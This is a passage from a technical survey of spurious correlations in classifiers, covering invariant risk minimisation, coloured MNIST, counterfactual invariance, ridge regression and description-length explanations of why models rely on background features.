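Whether an invariant feature is only partly informative depends on how the data were generated, which can be shown in a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The feature is only partly informative if, given that feature, some path still connects the spurious feature to the label. For sharp photographs, the diagram is background – shape → label, where the dash stands for whatever makes cows and grass occur together. Knowing the shape blocks the only path between background and label.

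### Where the extra information comes from

A spurious feature may be an effect of the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* mentions diabetes, where age and genes affect the disease and the disease affects glucose level. Knowing a person's age and genes still leaves much doubt about whether they have diabetes. Their glucose level removes some of that doubt because it responds to the disease itself. A drug that lowers glucose would change the relation between glucose and diabetes, but not the relation between genes and diabetes.

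Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical version, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, in which $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of $Y$ is $(X_1 + \sigma^2 X_2)/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the effect $X_2$ gets ten times the weight of the cause $X_1$, and including it lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91. $X_2$ helps because it contains the noise in $Y$, which $X_1$ does not. If $X_1$ determined $Y$ exactly, $X_2$ would add nothing, even though the causal graph would be the same.

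A spurious feature may also be caused by the recorded label, in which case it reproduces the label's errors. The clerk in the earlier example mislabelled one picture in ten, and the errors were unrelated to the background. Suppose the clerk also files each picture in a red or green folder according to the label just written, and the edge of the folder shows in the scan. The causal diagram is shape → recorded label → folder, with the clerk's errors as another cause of the recorded label. Shape predicts the recorded label 90% of the time, while the folder's colour predicts it every time because it matches the label even when the clerk is wrong.

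The invariant feature may also reach the classifier in damaged form. If someone labels the original photographs and the classifier receives blurred copies, arrows run from the animal to the label, to the blurred outline and to the background. Knowing the outline doesn't block the path label ← animal → background. In Ahuja and colleagues' case, the labellers see only the blurred picture and guess from the background, which adds an arrow from background to label. This case fits the definitions less well because the outline is no longer strictly invariant. The probability of a label given the outline changes whenever the labellers see different backgrounds.

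The label and the feature may also share a cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. Suppose writing quality affects votes, but books also attract positive reviews and book buyers vote more generously. The kind of product then affects both tone and votes, so a positive tone predicts votes even among equally well-written reviews.

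Selecting which examples enter a dataset can create a correlation that is absent from the population. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies receive but only excellent horror films do. Suppose half the films in each genre are good, and the dataset keeps every comedy but only the good horror films. A review's wording might make it 80% or 20% probable that a comedy is good, but for a horror film in the dataset the probability is 100% whatever the wording. This happens because genre and quality both affect inclusion (genre → inclusion ← quality). If the collector had instead chosen films by genre and wording, without regard to quality, genre would add no information about quality beyond the wording. In the linear cow-and-camel data that Ahuja and colleagues test, selection likewise links the background to the shape rather than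 to the label, so shape stays fully informative.

### Two versions of coloured MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues use this distinction to classify whole datasets. They assume several *environments*, such as countries or cameras, each with its own distribution. A map $\Phi^*$ extracts an invariant feature if $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)]$ is the same in every environment $e$ and the feature predicts the label at all. The feature is fully informative if the independence condition from the opening section holds in every environment, and partly informative otherwise. If the background helps in even one country out of fifty, the shape is only partly informative.

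Coloured MNIST exists in a version of each type. In the original, Arjovsky and colleagues label the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, flip 25% of the labels at random, and then colour each digit red or green to match the flipped label, with some errors. In the other version, which Ahuja and colleagues adapted from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the label is the digit itself and each digit has its own colour. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on both:

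| | Colour follows the noisy label | Colour follows the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 10 |
| Flipped labels | 25% | none |
| Colour in the two training environments | matches the label in 80% and 90% of images | the digit's own in 100% and 90%, otherwise random |
| Colour in the test | matches the label in 10% | random |
| Test accuracy, ERM | 16.8% | 60.3% |
| Test accuracy, invariant risk minimisation | 67.0% | 61.5% |
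| Test accuracy after training on uncorrelated colours | 70.4% | 99.0% |

The left-hand column is the binary case from the previous section, where shape is 75% reliable and colour is 85% reliable on average. The most accurate classifier for the training data follows the colour and would score 10% in the test. The versions also differ in the number of classes and in what happens to the colours in the test, so only comparisons within a column are informative, and comparing 16.8% with 60.3% doesn't show which kind of reliance is stronger.

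*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* also defines a version in which colour depends only on whether the label was flipped. Suppose 25% of labels are still flipped, and green marks a flipped label but the colour is wrong 10% of the time. Then 75% of green images have flipped labels, compared with only 3.6% of red ones. A classifier that reads the digit and reverses its answer on green images is 90% accurate, compared with 75% for one that uses only the digit. Yet green images divide almost evenly between the two labels, so colour and label are almost uncorrelated.

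### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, restate the division with a tool called partial information decomposition. It splits what the invariant feature $C$ and the spurious feature $S$ jointly reveal about the label $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y;C,S) = U_C + U_S + R + T.$$

$U_C$ and $U_S$ are the unique information, which only $C$ or only $S$ provides. $R$ is the redundant information, which either feature provides, and $T$ is the synergistic information, which requires both together. The definition they adopt is

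$$U_S = \min_Q I_Q(Y;S \mid C),$$

where $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the relation of the label to each feature separately. Taking the minimum removes whatever depends on how the two features combine.

The information in $C$ alone is its unique part plus the redundant part. Subtracting this from the total leaves $I(Y;S \mid C) = U_S + T$. An invariant feature is therefore fully informative exactly when the spurious feature has no unique information and there is no synergy. Halder and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's unique information is zero when the invariant feature is fully informative, though the redundant part can be large. Zero unique information doesn't guarantee that the invariant feature is fully informative, because there can still be synergy, as the last row of the following table shows. The amounts are in bits and assume equally common classes.

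| | Unique to shape | Unique to the spurious feature | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's random slips, background follows the animal | 0.21 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Coloured MNIST, colour follows the noisy label | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Coloured MNIST, colour marks the flip | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

In the middle row, the shape has no unique information, because adding noise to a cue that is right 85% of the time produces one that is right 75% of the time. Halder and colleagues similarly argue that when features are partly informative, the spurious feature can carry more information about the label than the invariant one does. Only differences between environments, which are lost when the training data are pooled, can show that the shape is the feature whose relationship to the label will stay the same.

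### How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses those differences. It divides the classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts something from the input, and a top part $w$, which turns the result into a prediction. IRM accepts a representation only if one and the same $w$ is optimal on top of it in every training environment. Among the accepted pairs it selects the one with the lowest total loss:

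$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. With the log loss, the optimal $w$ reports the probability of the label given $\Phi(X)$, so the constraint requires this probability to be the same everywhere.

In the original coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other, so a representation that extracts only colour fails IRM's invariance requirement. A representation that extracts both colour and shape fails for the same reason. Shape alone meets the requirement because it matches the label in 75% of the images in both environments. A representation that extracts nothing also meets it, but its loss is higher, so IRM selects shape.

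Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact version hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ at the number 1 and add a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying all the scores by a common factor would lower the loss in that environment. Suppose a classifier sees only the colour and gives it a score of $\pm a$. Its confidence is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and if the colour matches the label at rate $q$, the gradient is $a(\sigma(a) - q)$. The gradient is zero only when the confidence equals the match rate, so it cannot be zero in both an environment with an 80% match rate and one with a 90% match rate.

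The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. The best colour-only classifier for the pooled data has a confidence of 85% and a penalty of 0.0075 per environment. The shape rule has no penalty, but its log loss is higher by 0.14 per environment, so it achieves a lower objective than the colour classifier only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Ahuja and colleagues tried 25 values from 0.1 to 18,000 and obtained the 67% in the table by using labelled images from the test distribution to choose among them. When they chose by accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution, where relying on colour improves accuracy, IRM scored between 16% and 18%, no better than ERM. The 67% is evidence that the objective can lead to a classifier based on shape, but not that developers could find the right setting without knowing how the test differs.

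### How far the guarantee reaches

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, a predictor that satisfies the constraint in training satisfies it in all environments. The proof requires sufficiently different training environments, and the number required grows with the number of input dimensions. Classification needs stronger assumptions. According to Ahuja and colleagues, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves that IRM succeeds for linear classification with partly informative features if both kinds of feature take only values that also occur in training.

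The number of environments also affects error in this setting. Ahuja and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data that followed Rosenfeld's model, where training on uncorrelated data gives 1% error. With three environments, IRM and ERM both had 48% error. With six, IRM's error fell to 14% and ERM's to 33%, although both varied widely between runs.

The practical penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces, because it measures only whether rescaling the scores would reduce the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a classifier that is not invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty. A small calculation with the squared loss shows that one can. Both features and the label are coded as $\pm1$, shape is right 90% of the time instead of 75%, and colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of images as before. The score $0.625\,C + 0.331\,S$ then has a penalty of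 exactly zero in both environments and an average loss of 0.27, against 0.36 for the best classifier that uses only shape. The score that uses colour therefore achieves a lower value of the objective for every $\lambda$.

In this example the shape still determines the sign of the score, so accuracy stays at 90% if the colours reverse, but the loss rises to 0.76. On variants of coloured MNIST, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found the clearest failures of the practical penalty when colour was the invariant feature and the digit was the spurious one.

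### Why it fails when the invariant feature is fully informative

When the colour follows the digit, even the exact constraint doesn't exclude the colour. The digit and colour together determine the label in every environment, so a representation containing both satisfies the constraint, as the digit alone does. In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{sp}}|$ satisfies the constraint under the zero-one loss, and Ahuja and colleagues note that even infinitely many environments would not rule out any of them.

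The right-hand column of the table fits this, with IRM at 61.5% and ERM at 60.3%. So does an experiment in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used another version of coloured MNIST with two colours per class, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, but training on greyscale images worked perfectly, so the digit contained everything a classifier needed.

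Ahuja and colleagues also examine which changes between training and test data a classifier can handle when the invariant feature is fully informative. If a gap separates the classes and the invariant feature may take values that never occurred in training, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error, because many boundaries through the gap fit the training data equally well. If the two features appear only in combinations that occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, and a classifier that relies on the background makes no extra errors. If only the background leaves its training range, as with the far greener field in the opening section, both methods fail.

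These theorems concern the best solutions for the training distribution, and they do not explain the accompanying experiment. About 2,000 of the 40,000 training images had randomly drawn colours, so the digits appeared in each other's colours during training, and the test introduced no new colours. The theorems cover linear classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but if they applied here, ERM would succeed. It scored 60%, against 99% on the same task with uncorrelated colours. The failure must come from the limited sample or the way training proceeds.

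### The information-bottleneck repair

Ahuja and colleagues propose choosing the accurate classifier whose representation has the lowest entropy, an idea known as the information bottleneck. In the two-dimensional example with 90% agreement, a representation containing both features has an entropy of 1.02. Shape alone has an entropy of 0.69 and still predicts without error, so the bottleneck selects it.

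The bottleneck can mislead when the invariant feature is only partly informative. If the label depends on two binary invariant features plus noise, and a single binary colour follows the noisy label closely, the colour is both more accurate and simpler. Ahuja and colleagues therefore keep the IRM penalty and add a term for the bottleneck:

$$\sum_e \Big(R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\text{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

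Variance stands in for entropy because it is easier to compute and, for a given variance, sets an upper limit on the entropy.

On the linear cow-and-camel data with three environments, adding the bottleneck to ERM reduced the error from 42% to zero. On coloured MNIST with digit-determined colours, it raised accuracy from 60% to 72%, with or without the IRM penalty. Ahuja and colleagues describe the bottleneck's results on fully informative data as close to those of training without the correlation, but here accuracy is still 27 points below that level. On the original coloured MNIST, ERM with the bottleneck scored 50%, the same as always giving one answer. On camera-trap photographs of wild animals, it scored 56.4%, compared with 49.8% for ERM alone.

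### Whether using the spurious feature is a mistake

All these methods aim to discard the spurious feature. If the feature adds information, discarding it lowers accuracy wherever its relation to the label holds, and researchers disagree about whether the loss is acceptable.

Veitch and colleagues argue for discarding it. They require a classifier $f$ to be *counterfactually invariant*, meaning that $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$, where $Z$ is something that should not matter and $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been with $Z = z$. For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a review should not change its predicted helpfulness.

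Nobody observes both versions of the same review, but counterfactual invariance implies conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. Where the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, a counterfactually invariant prediction must be independent of $Z$ given the label. Where the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to $Z$, the prediction must be unconditionally independent of $Z$. Training can penalise violations of either condition, but the penalty must match the causal structure.

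They tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal about the star rating. Switching the signal changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the matching penalty, and in at least 2.8% with the mismatched one. In another experiment, they trained models to predict helpfulness from reviews in which positive tone and helpfulness agreed 30% of the time. When the two agreed 80% of the time in the test, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate on that test but somewhat less accurate on the training distribution.

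In their theory, the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss across domains with the same causal structure and label frequencies, if the association with $Z$ is purely spurious and no value of $Z$ determines the label. Otherwise, requiring counterfactual invariance can discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful in every domain, but a counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore the added detail.

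*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* takes the opposite view, that a classifier should keep the spurious feature and relearn its meaning in each new domain. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, needs no labels there. It uses the shape to guess the label of each new example, measures how the guesses vary with the colour, corrects for the error rate of the guesses, and adds the log-odds of shape and colour as in the previous section. If $\hat Y$ is the guess and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the rates at which guesses are right in the two classes, the correction is

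$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S) = \frac{P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid S) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose shape is right 75% of the time and a colour that used to indicate label 1 now does so only 10% of the time. The method guesses each label at random, using the probabilities that the shape gives, so it is right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. It guesses label 1 for 40% of images of that colour. The correction gives $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$, the true rate. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error in the 40% by four, so weak shape information requires many unlabelled examples.

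On coloured MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test images. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it added two to three points in each style. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, it had no clear advantage over other well-tuned methods.

The method assumes that the shape keeps its relation to the label, that its probabilities are accurate, and that shape and colour err independently given the label. The paper reports 88.6% on synthetic data that violate the independence assumption, but other violations can be harmful. With the clerk's random slips, shape predicts the recorded label 90% of the time, and guesses drawn from it are "cow" for 82% of the pictures on grass. The guesses are right 82% of the time, so the correction gives $(0.82 + 0.82 - 1)/0.64 = 1$. Grass then seems to guarantee the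 label "cow", so the combined classifier follows the background and is right 82% of the time instead of 90%. Stable Feature Boosting includes a training penalty meant to exclude features that share their errors with the shape, and whether it avoids this failure depends on how well that penalty works.

The right position depends on why the feature is unwelcome. If $Z$ is a person's sex or race, counterfactual invariance coincides with a standard definition of fairness, as Veitch and colleagues point out, and a gain in accuracy doesn't answer the objection. If the only worry is that the relation may change, relearning it is better when the developers have a batch of unlabelled examples from the new domain and the assumptions hold. If a classifier must label a single picture from an unknown place, there is no such batch, and ignoring the background is safer.

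## When limited data makes a redundant spurious feature useful

If the true probabilities were known, the background of a sharp photograph would not help predict the label once shape was taken into account. But a learner has to estimate those probabilities from examples. With few examples, a rule that uses the background can predict better on the training distribution than a rule that uses shape, because learning the background rule involves estimating less.

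Statisticians know the general effect from linear regression. According to *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), a model that leaves out real influences on the outcome can predict better than the true model when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted influences are weak or the predictors are highly correlated.

Suppose the label is a numerical sum of a shape signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.25. The shape signal is a weighted sum of 400 independent Gaussian measurements with unknown weights, and one background measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the shape signal. Least squares on the shape measurements estimates 400 weights from $n$ examples, which adds $0.25 \times 400/(n-401)$ to the mean squared error. Least squares on the background estimates only one weight, but it misses 19% of the signal's variance however large $n$ is ($1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$). The background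 gives better predictions until $n$ reaches about 926.

The Bayes-optimal predictor uses only shape at every sample size, but the rule with the lowest expected error after training on $n$ examples changes with $n$. Hermann and colleagues' measure of bias subtracts only the Bayes-optimal classifier's reliance, so it would count all of the reliance on the background here as bias.

### A measure of what the predictor has learned

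Developers rarely choose between whole sets of features like this. More often, they give the learner all the features and discourage large weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse how this affects a redundant spurious feature. In their model, the invariant feature $C$ and the spurious feature $S$ each have $d$ components. The label $Y$ is a weighted sum of the components of $C$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so $S$ is related to the label only through its correlation with $C$. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\|w\|^2$.

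To measure the learned reliance, they give the trained predictor $f$ the background from one example and the foreground $\tilde C$ from an unrelated one, and compare its output with the label of the example that supplied the background:

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde C, S),\,Y\big).$$

$M$ is positive if a boat's blue background pushes the output towards "boat" even when the image shows a truck, and zero if the predictor does not use $S$.

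Without a penalty, $M$ is zero on average. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one training input per row, and $w^*$ the true weights, which are zero for every number in $S$. Least squares then gives

$$\hat w = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top(Zw^* + \varepsilon) = w^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon.$$

The last term depends on the label noise $\varepsilon$, which is unrelated to the inputs and averages to zero. A model fitted to any single training set puts some weight on the background by chance, but has no systematic tendency to do so.

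### Two variables

A penalty on the squared norm of the weights creates such a tendency. Suppose $C$ and $S$ are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation $a = 0.9$, and $Y$ equals $C$ plus noise. Weights of $(1, 0)$ predict as well as possible and have a squared norm of 1. Weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ add only 0.05 to the squared error and halve the squared norm. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the added error plus the penalty is 0.20 for the true weights and 0.15 for the even split. The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so splitting the weight between correlated features reduces the penalty while adding little error.

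With unlimited data and a penalty of $t$, the best weights are

$$w_C = \frac{1+t-a^2}{(1+t)^2-a^2}, \qquad w_S = \frac{a\,t}{(1+t)^2-a^2}.$$

Multiplying $w_S$ by the covariance of $S$ with the label, which is $a$, gives

$$M = \frac{a^2 t}{(1+t)^2 - a^2}.$$

This is zero at $t = 0$, rises, then falls back towards zero as a heavy penalty shrinks every weight. It peaks where its derivative is zero, at $t = \sqrt{1-a^2}$. For $a = 0.9$, the peak is at $t \approx 0.44$, where $M \approx 0.28$ and the weights are 0.50 on shape and 0.31 on the background.

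In many dimensions and with limited data, ridge regression behaves on average as if the penalty were somewhat larger than $\lambda$. Bombari and Mondelli compute this effective penalty $t$ from

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{t} = \frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma + tI)^{-1}\Sigma\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all $2d$ inputs. They prove that $M$ is then close to a fixed value with high probability, for Gaussian inputs with an invertible, well-behaved covariance and with $n$ and $d$ growing in proportion. If each shape measurement has one background partner at correlation $a$, and the inputs are otherwise uncorrelated, that fixed value is exactly the two-variable formula.

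### Why the best penalty leaves some reliance

Raising the penalty from zero makes the weights less sensitive to label noise, which immediately reduces test error. It also biases the weights, but the resulting error grows as $t^2$ and is negligible at first. So whenever there are more examples than inputs ($2d < n$), a small penalty lowers the test error, and $M$ rises from zero over the same range.

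To show that test error reaches its minimum before $M$ starts to fall, Bombari and Mondelli also assume that the shape measurements are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. They prove that $M$ rises at least until $t$ reaches the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $S$'s covariance given $C$. With enough examples per dimension, test error is rising once $t$ passes the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is never larger than that square root. In the two-variable case, the square root is 0.44 and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is 0.1.

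The table below applies their formulas to 400 shape measurements, each paired with one background measurement at correlation 0.9, and label noise with variance 0.25. Each error is the mean squared error minus the noise variance. Shuffled backgrounds are independent of the shapes.

| Examples | Best $\lambda$ | $M$ at best $\lambda$ | Error, no penalty | Error, best $\lambda$ | Shuffled, no penalty | Shuffled, best $\lambda$ |
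|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0104 | 0.0099 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0053 | 0.0052 |

With 2,000 examples, the best penalty almost halves the ordinary test error and leaves $M$ at 0.23, below its peak. With 200,000 examples, the penalty barely reduces the error, and $M$ is almost zero.

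The last two columns show that a larger $M$ does not always mean more harm. Bombari and Mondelli show that a larger $M$ raises a lower bound on the error with shuffled backgrounds if the predictor's outputs have the same variance as the true values. In the first row, however, the penalty raises $M$ from 0 to 0.23 while the error on shuffled backgrounds falls from 0.88 to 0.32. The unpenalised predictor puts large accidental weights on the background, both positive and negative, which cancel in $M$ but still spoil its predictions when the backgrounds change. The penalty replaces this accidental reliance on the background with a smaller, systematic one.

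Their sufficient condition would also require about 840,000 examples in this case, although the conclusion already holds at 2,000. They suggest that MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, have enough images per dimension, but the explicit condition also involves the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is zero in MNIST because some border pixels are always black. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) shows that the best penalty can even be negative when inputs outnumber examples and there is little noise.

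### Whether the background is really useful

Bombari and Mondelli conclude that learning spurious correlations can help test performance. In the case with 2,000 examples, this is true only for a learner without information about which inputs measure the shape and which the background. For that learner, the ridge penalty reduces error, and reliance on the background is a side effect. Least squares on the 400 shape measurements alone would have an error of 0.063, below the 0.093 of the best ridge predictor with all 800 inputs.

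The background can itself be useful if it varies mostly in one direction. In the paper's Gaussian experiments, a single shape measurement determines the label apart from noise, and its background partner can have a much larger variance than the other inputs. If that variance is 15, the partner's correlation with the shape measurement is 0.98. A small weight on the partner then produces a large output, so a heavy penalty can suppress the hundreds of irrelevant inputs while the predictor still uses this one. By the same formulas, the lowest error with 2,000 examples is 0.054, against 0.058 for the best ridge predictor that uses only shape. At that optimum, $M$ is 0.81 and the weight on the shape measurement is only 0.07. $M$ has just passed its peak, so the result about the rising range does not hold here, and reliance is higher than in any row of the table.

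They varied this property directly in experiments. On Gaussian data with $d = 400$ and a fixed penalty, $M$ rose and test error fell as the background's largest eigenvalue grew. For CIFAR-10, they used only boats and trucks, treating the central 22-by-22 square of each image as the invariant feature and the border around it as the spurious one. Adding random noise to the border made its variation less concentrated, which lowered $M$ and raised test error.

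The trade-off appeared on Gaussian data and on a two-digit version of Color-MNIST, where zeros were mostly blue and ones mostly red. As $\lambda$ increased around 0.1, test error fell and $M$ rose. $M$ peaked near $\lambda = 1$ on the Gaussian data and near $\lambda = 10$ on the digits. The digits don't fit the model exactly because the colour occupies the same pixels as the shape.

Neural networks with one hidden layer of 300 units differed in that they relied on the spurious feature even when $\lambda$ was almost zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a simpler network, whose very wide hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. They prove that such a network, trained with no penalty, predicts almost exactly like ridge regression with penalty $2dr/n$, where $r$ compares the nonlinear part of the hidden units' response with the linear part. For the common tanh response $r$ is about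 0.1, so with $2d = 800$ and $n = 2{,}000$ the equivalent penalty is about 0.04. $M$ was clearly positive in that experiment, and near zero for a response with $r$ of about 0.01. The theorem does not cover networks that train their hidden layer, so for those the result is only suggestive.

### The cost of describing a predictor

In every row of the table, $n$ times the best penalty is 200. Multiplying the ridge objective by $n$ therefore gives a fixed price on the weights plus a total error that grows with the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the same structure to neural networks, using the principle of minimum description length. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender can first transmit a predictor $p$ and then only the information needed to correct its uncertainty.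 The expected total, in bits, is

$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,\ell(p), \qquad \ell(p) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)],$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the predictor's description and $\ell(p)$ the average cost of a label given the predictor. Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave approximately as if they minimised this total.

An invariant predictor that costs more to describe than a shortcut has the lower total when $L_{\text{inv}} + N\ell_{\text{inv}} < L_{\text{sp}} + N\ell_{\text{sp}}$, that is, when

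$$N > \frac{L_{\text{inv}} - L_{\text{sp}}}{\ell_{\text{sp}} - \ell_{\text{inv}}}.$$

A background shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits per label to encode. If an error-free shape predictor takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives a shorter total description after about 21,300 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, it leaves 0.081 bits per label, and the threshold rises to about 124,000 examples. Random labelling errors also raise the threshold. With one label in ten flipped, the shape predictor leaves 0.469 bits per label and the 90% shortcut leaves 0.680, so the threshold is about 47,400 examples.

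When the invariant feature, shape, is only partly informative, the same inequality also gives an upper limit on the sample sizes at which the learner relies on shape alone. If a predictor that also uses spurious features is more accurate but has a longer description, the learner adopts it only once the sample is large enough. The learner therefore relies on shape alone over an intermediate range of sample sizes, and more data eventually makes the classifier less robust.

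### Tests on coloured and watermarked digits

Marty and colleagues tested both limits on handwritten digits, with the label showing whether the digit was 5 or more. To test the lower limit, they made the colour agree with the label in 75% of images, while the digit always matched it. To test the upper limit, they flipped 15% of the labels and added a watermark, a column of black and white pixels whose pattern came from one of two banks of 50. The bank determined whether red went with the label for high digits or the label for low ones. Neither colour nor watermark predicted the label alone, but together they determined it, even when it had been flipped. To use them, the network had to learn which bank each of the 100 patterns belonged to.

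The description length of a network is hard to compute, so they estimated it from learning speed. They trained a network on a growing set of examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much its loss on new examples exceeded that of the fully trained network. If the excess is 0.5 bits per label over the first 1,000 examples and almost zero afterwards, the description length is about 500 bits.

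After about 620 examples, a 500-bit predictor would beat a colour rule that takes almost no bits to describe and is right 75% of the time. The network in this illustration has not finished learning the digit by then, so Marty and colleagues include partly trained predictors among the candidates.

They then trained small networks on samples of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see how far accuracy fell. The networks switched features near the predicted sample sizes, from colour to digit and, in the watermark task, from digit to watermark. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks. But the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a jump because each candidate uses a separate set of features.

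The agreement is strong evidence that learning curves for single features predict which feature a network will use when several are present. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise description length, because the estimate of $L(p)$ comes from training the same kind of network and so already reflects that network's inductive biases. A feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. All the networks were also small, with two hidden layers. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining would shorten the description of the invariant predictor and so reduce the data it needs, but they did not test this.

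### What more data changes

With more data, a classifier loses its reason to use a redundant background, but if the invariant feature is only partly informative, as in the blurred photographs, it learns to use the background more precisely. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* finds a similar division. If only the distribution of inputs changes between environments, ERM and IRM approach the same solution as data accumulate, and neither is clearly better on finite samples. If the label causes the spurious feature or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased however much data there is.

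For ridge regression, the incentive disappears only if developers reduce the penalty as the data grow. In the example with correlation 0.9, keeping $\lambda$ at 0.1 would leave $M$ at 0.20 even with unlimited data. With the best penalty and a large sample, $M$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the data only halves it. Tanaka and colleagues found that doubling the training set barely helped on stretched problems, but this is therefore weak evidence against this explanation. Training on samples that differ by a factor of ten or more would be a better test.

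A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain ERM's failure on the version of coloured MNIST where each digit has its own colour. About 5% of the 40,000 training images had random colours, so encoding the labels from colour alone takes about 0.41 bits per label, or some 16,300 bits in total. Predicting from the digit's shape should therefore give a shorter total description, unless the shape predictor takes at least 16,300 bits more to describe than the colour predictor. A network that guessed blindly on its first 3,000 images, at 3.3 bits each, and read digits perfectly from then on would need only about 10,000 bits, yet ERM relied heavily on colour. A network that mixes the two features could produce this result, but a theory in which each candidate uses only one feature cannot predict how much reliance on colour should remain.

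## Why large margins and slow convergence favour a redundant spurious feature

Neither missing information nor a shortage of data explains why ERM fails on the digits with their own colours. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for causes that remain even when a task is as easy as possible. They set five conditions for an easy task, each ruling out one way a classifier could fail, and then asked why linear classifiers still use the background.

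### Five conditions for an easy task

| Condition | Cause of failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| The invariant features determine the label in every domain | The background adds information, as in blurred photographs |
| The invariant features have the same distribution in every domain | The animals themselves become harder to tell apart |
| Given the label, the invariant and spurious features are independent | Shape and background fit together in a pattern that later breaks |
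| In training, the spurious feature is one number with two values, $+B$ and $-B$ | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
| The classifier receives the two kinds of feature in separate coordinates | Shape and background are mixed in the same input |

The first condition excludes the partly informative features discussed earlier. The paper gives an example of what happens when each of the others fails.

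If the true boundary between the classes lies at $x_{\text{inv}} = -0.5$ and all training examples lie at $\pm2$ or $\pm3$, the max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0. The classifier then misclassifies a cow at $-0.4$, even though it does not use the background.

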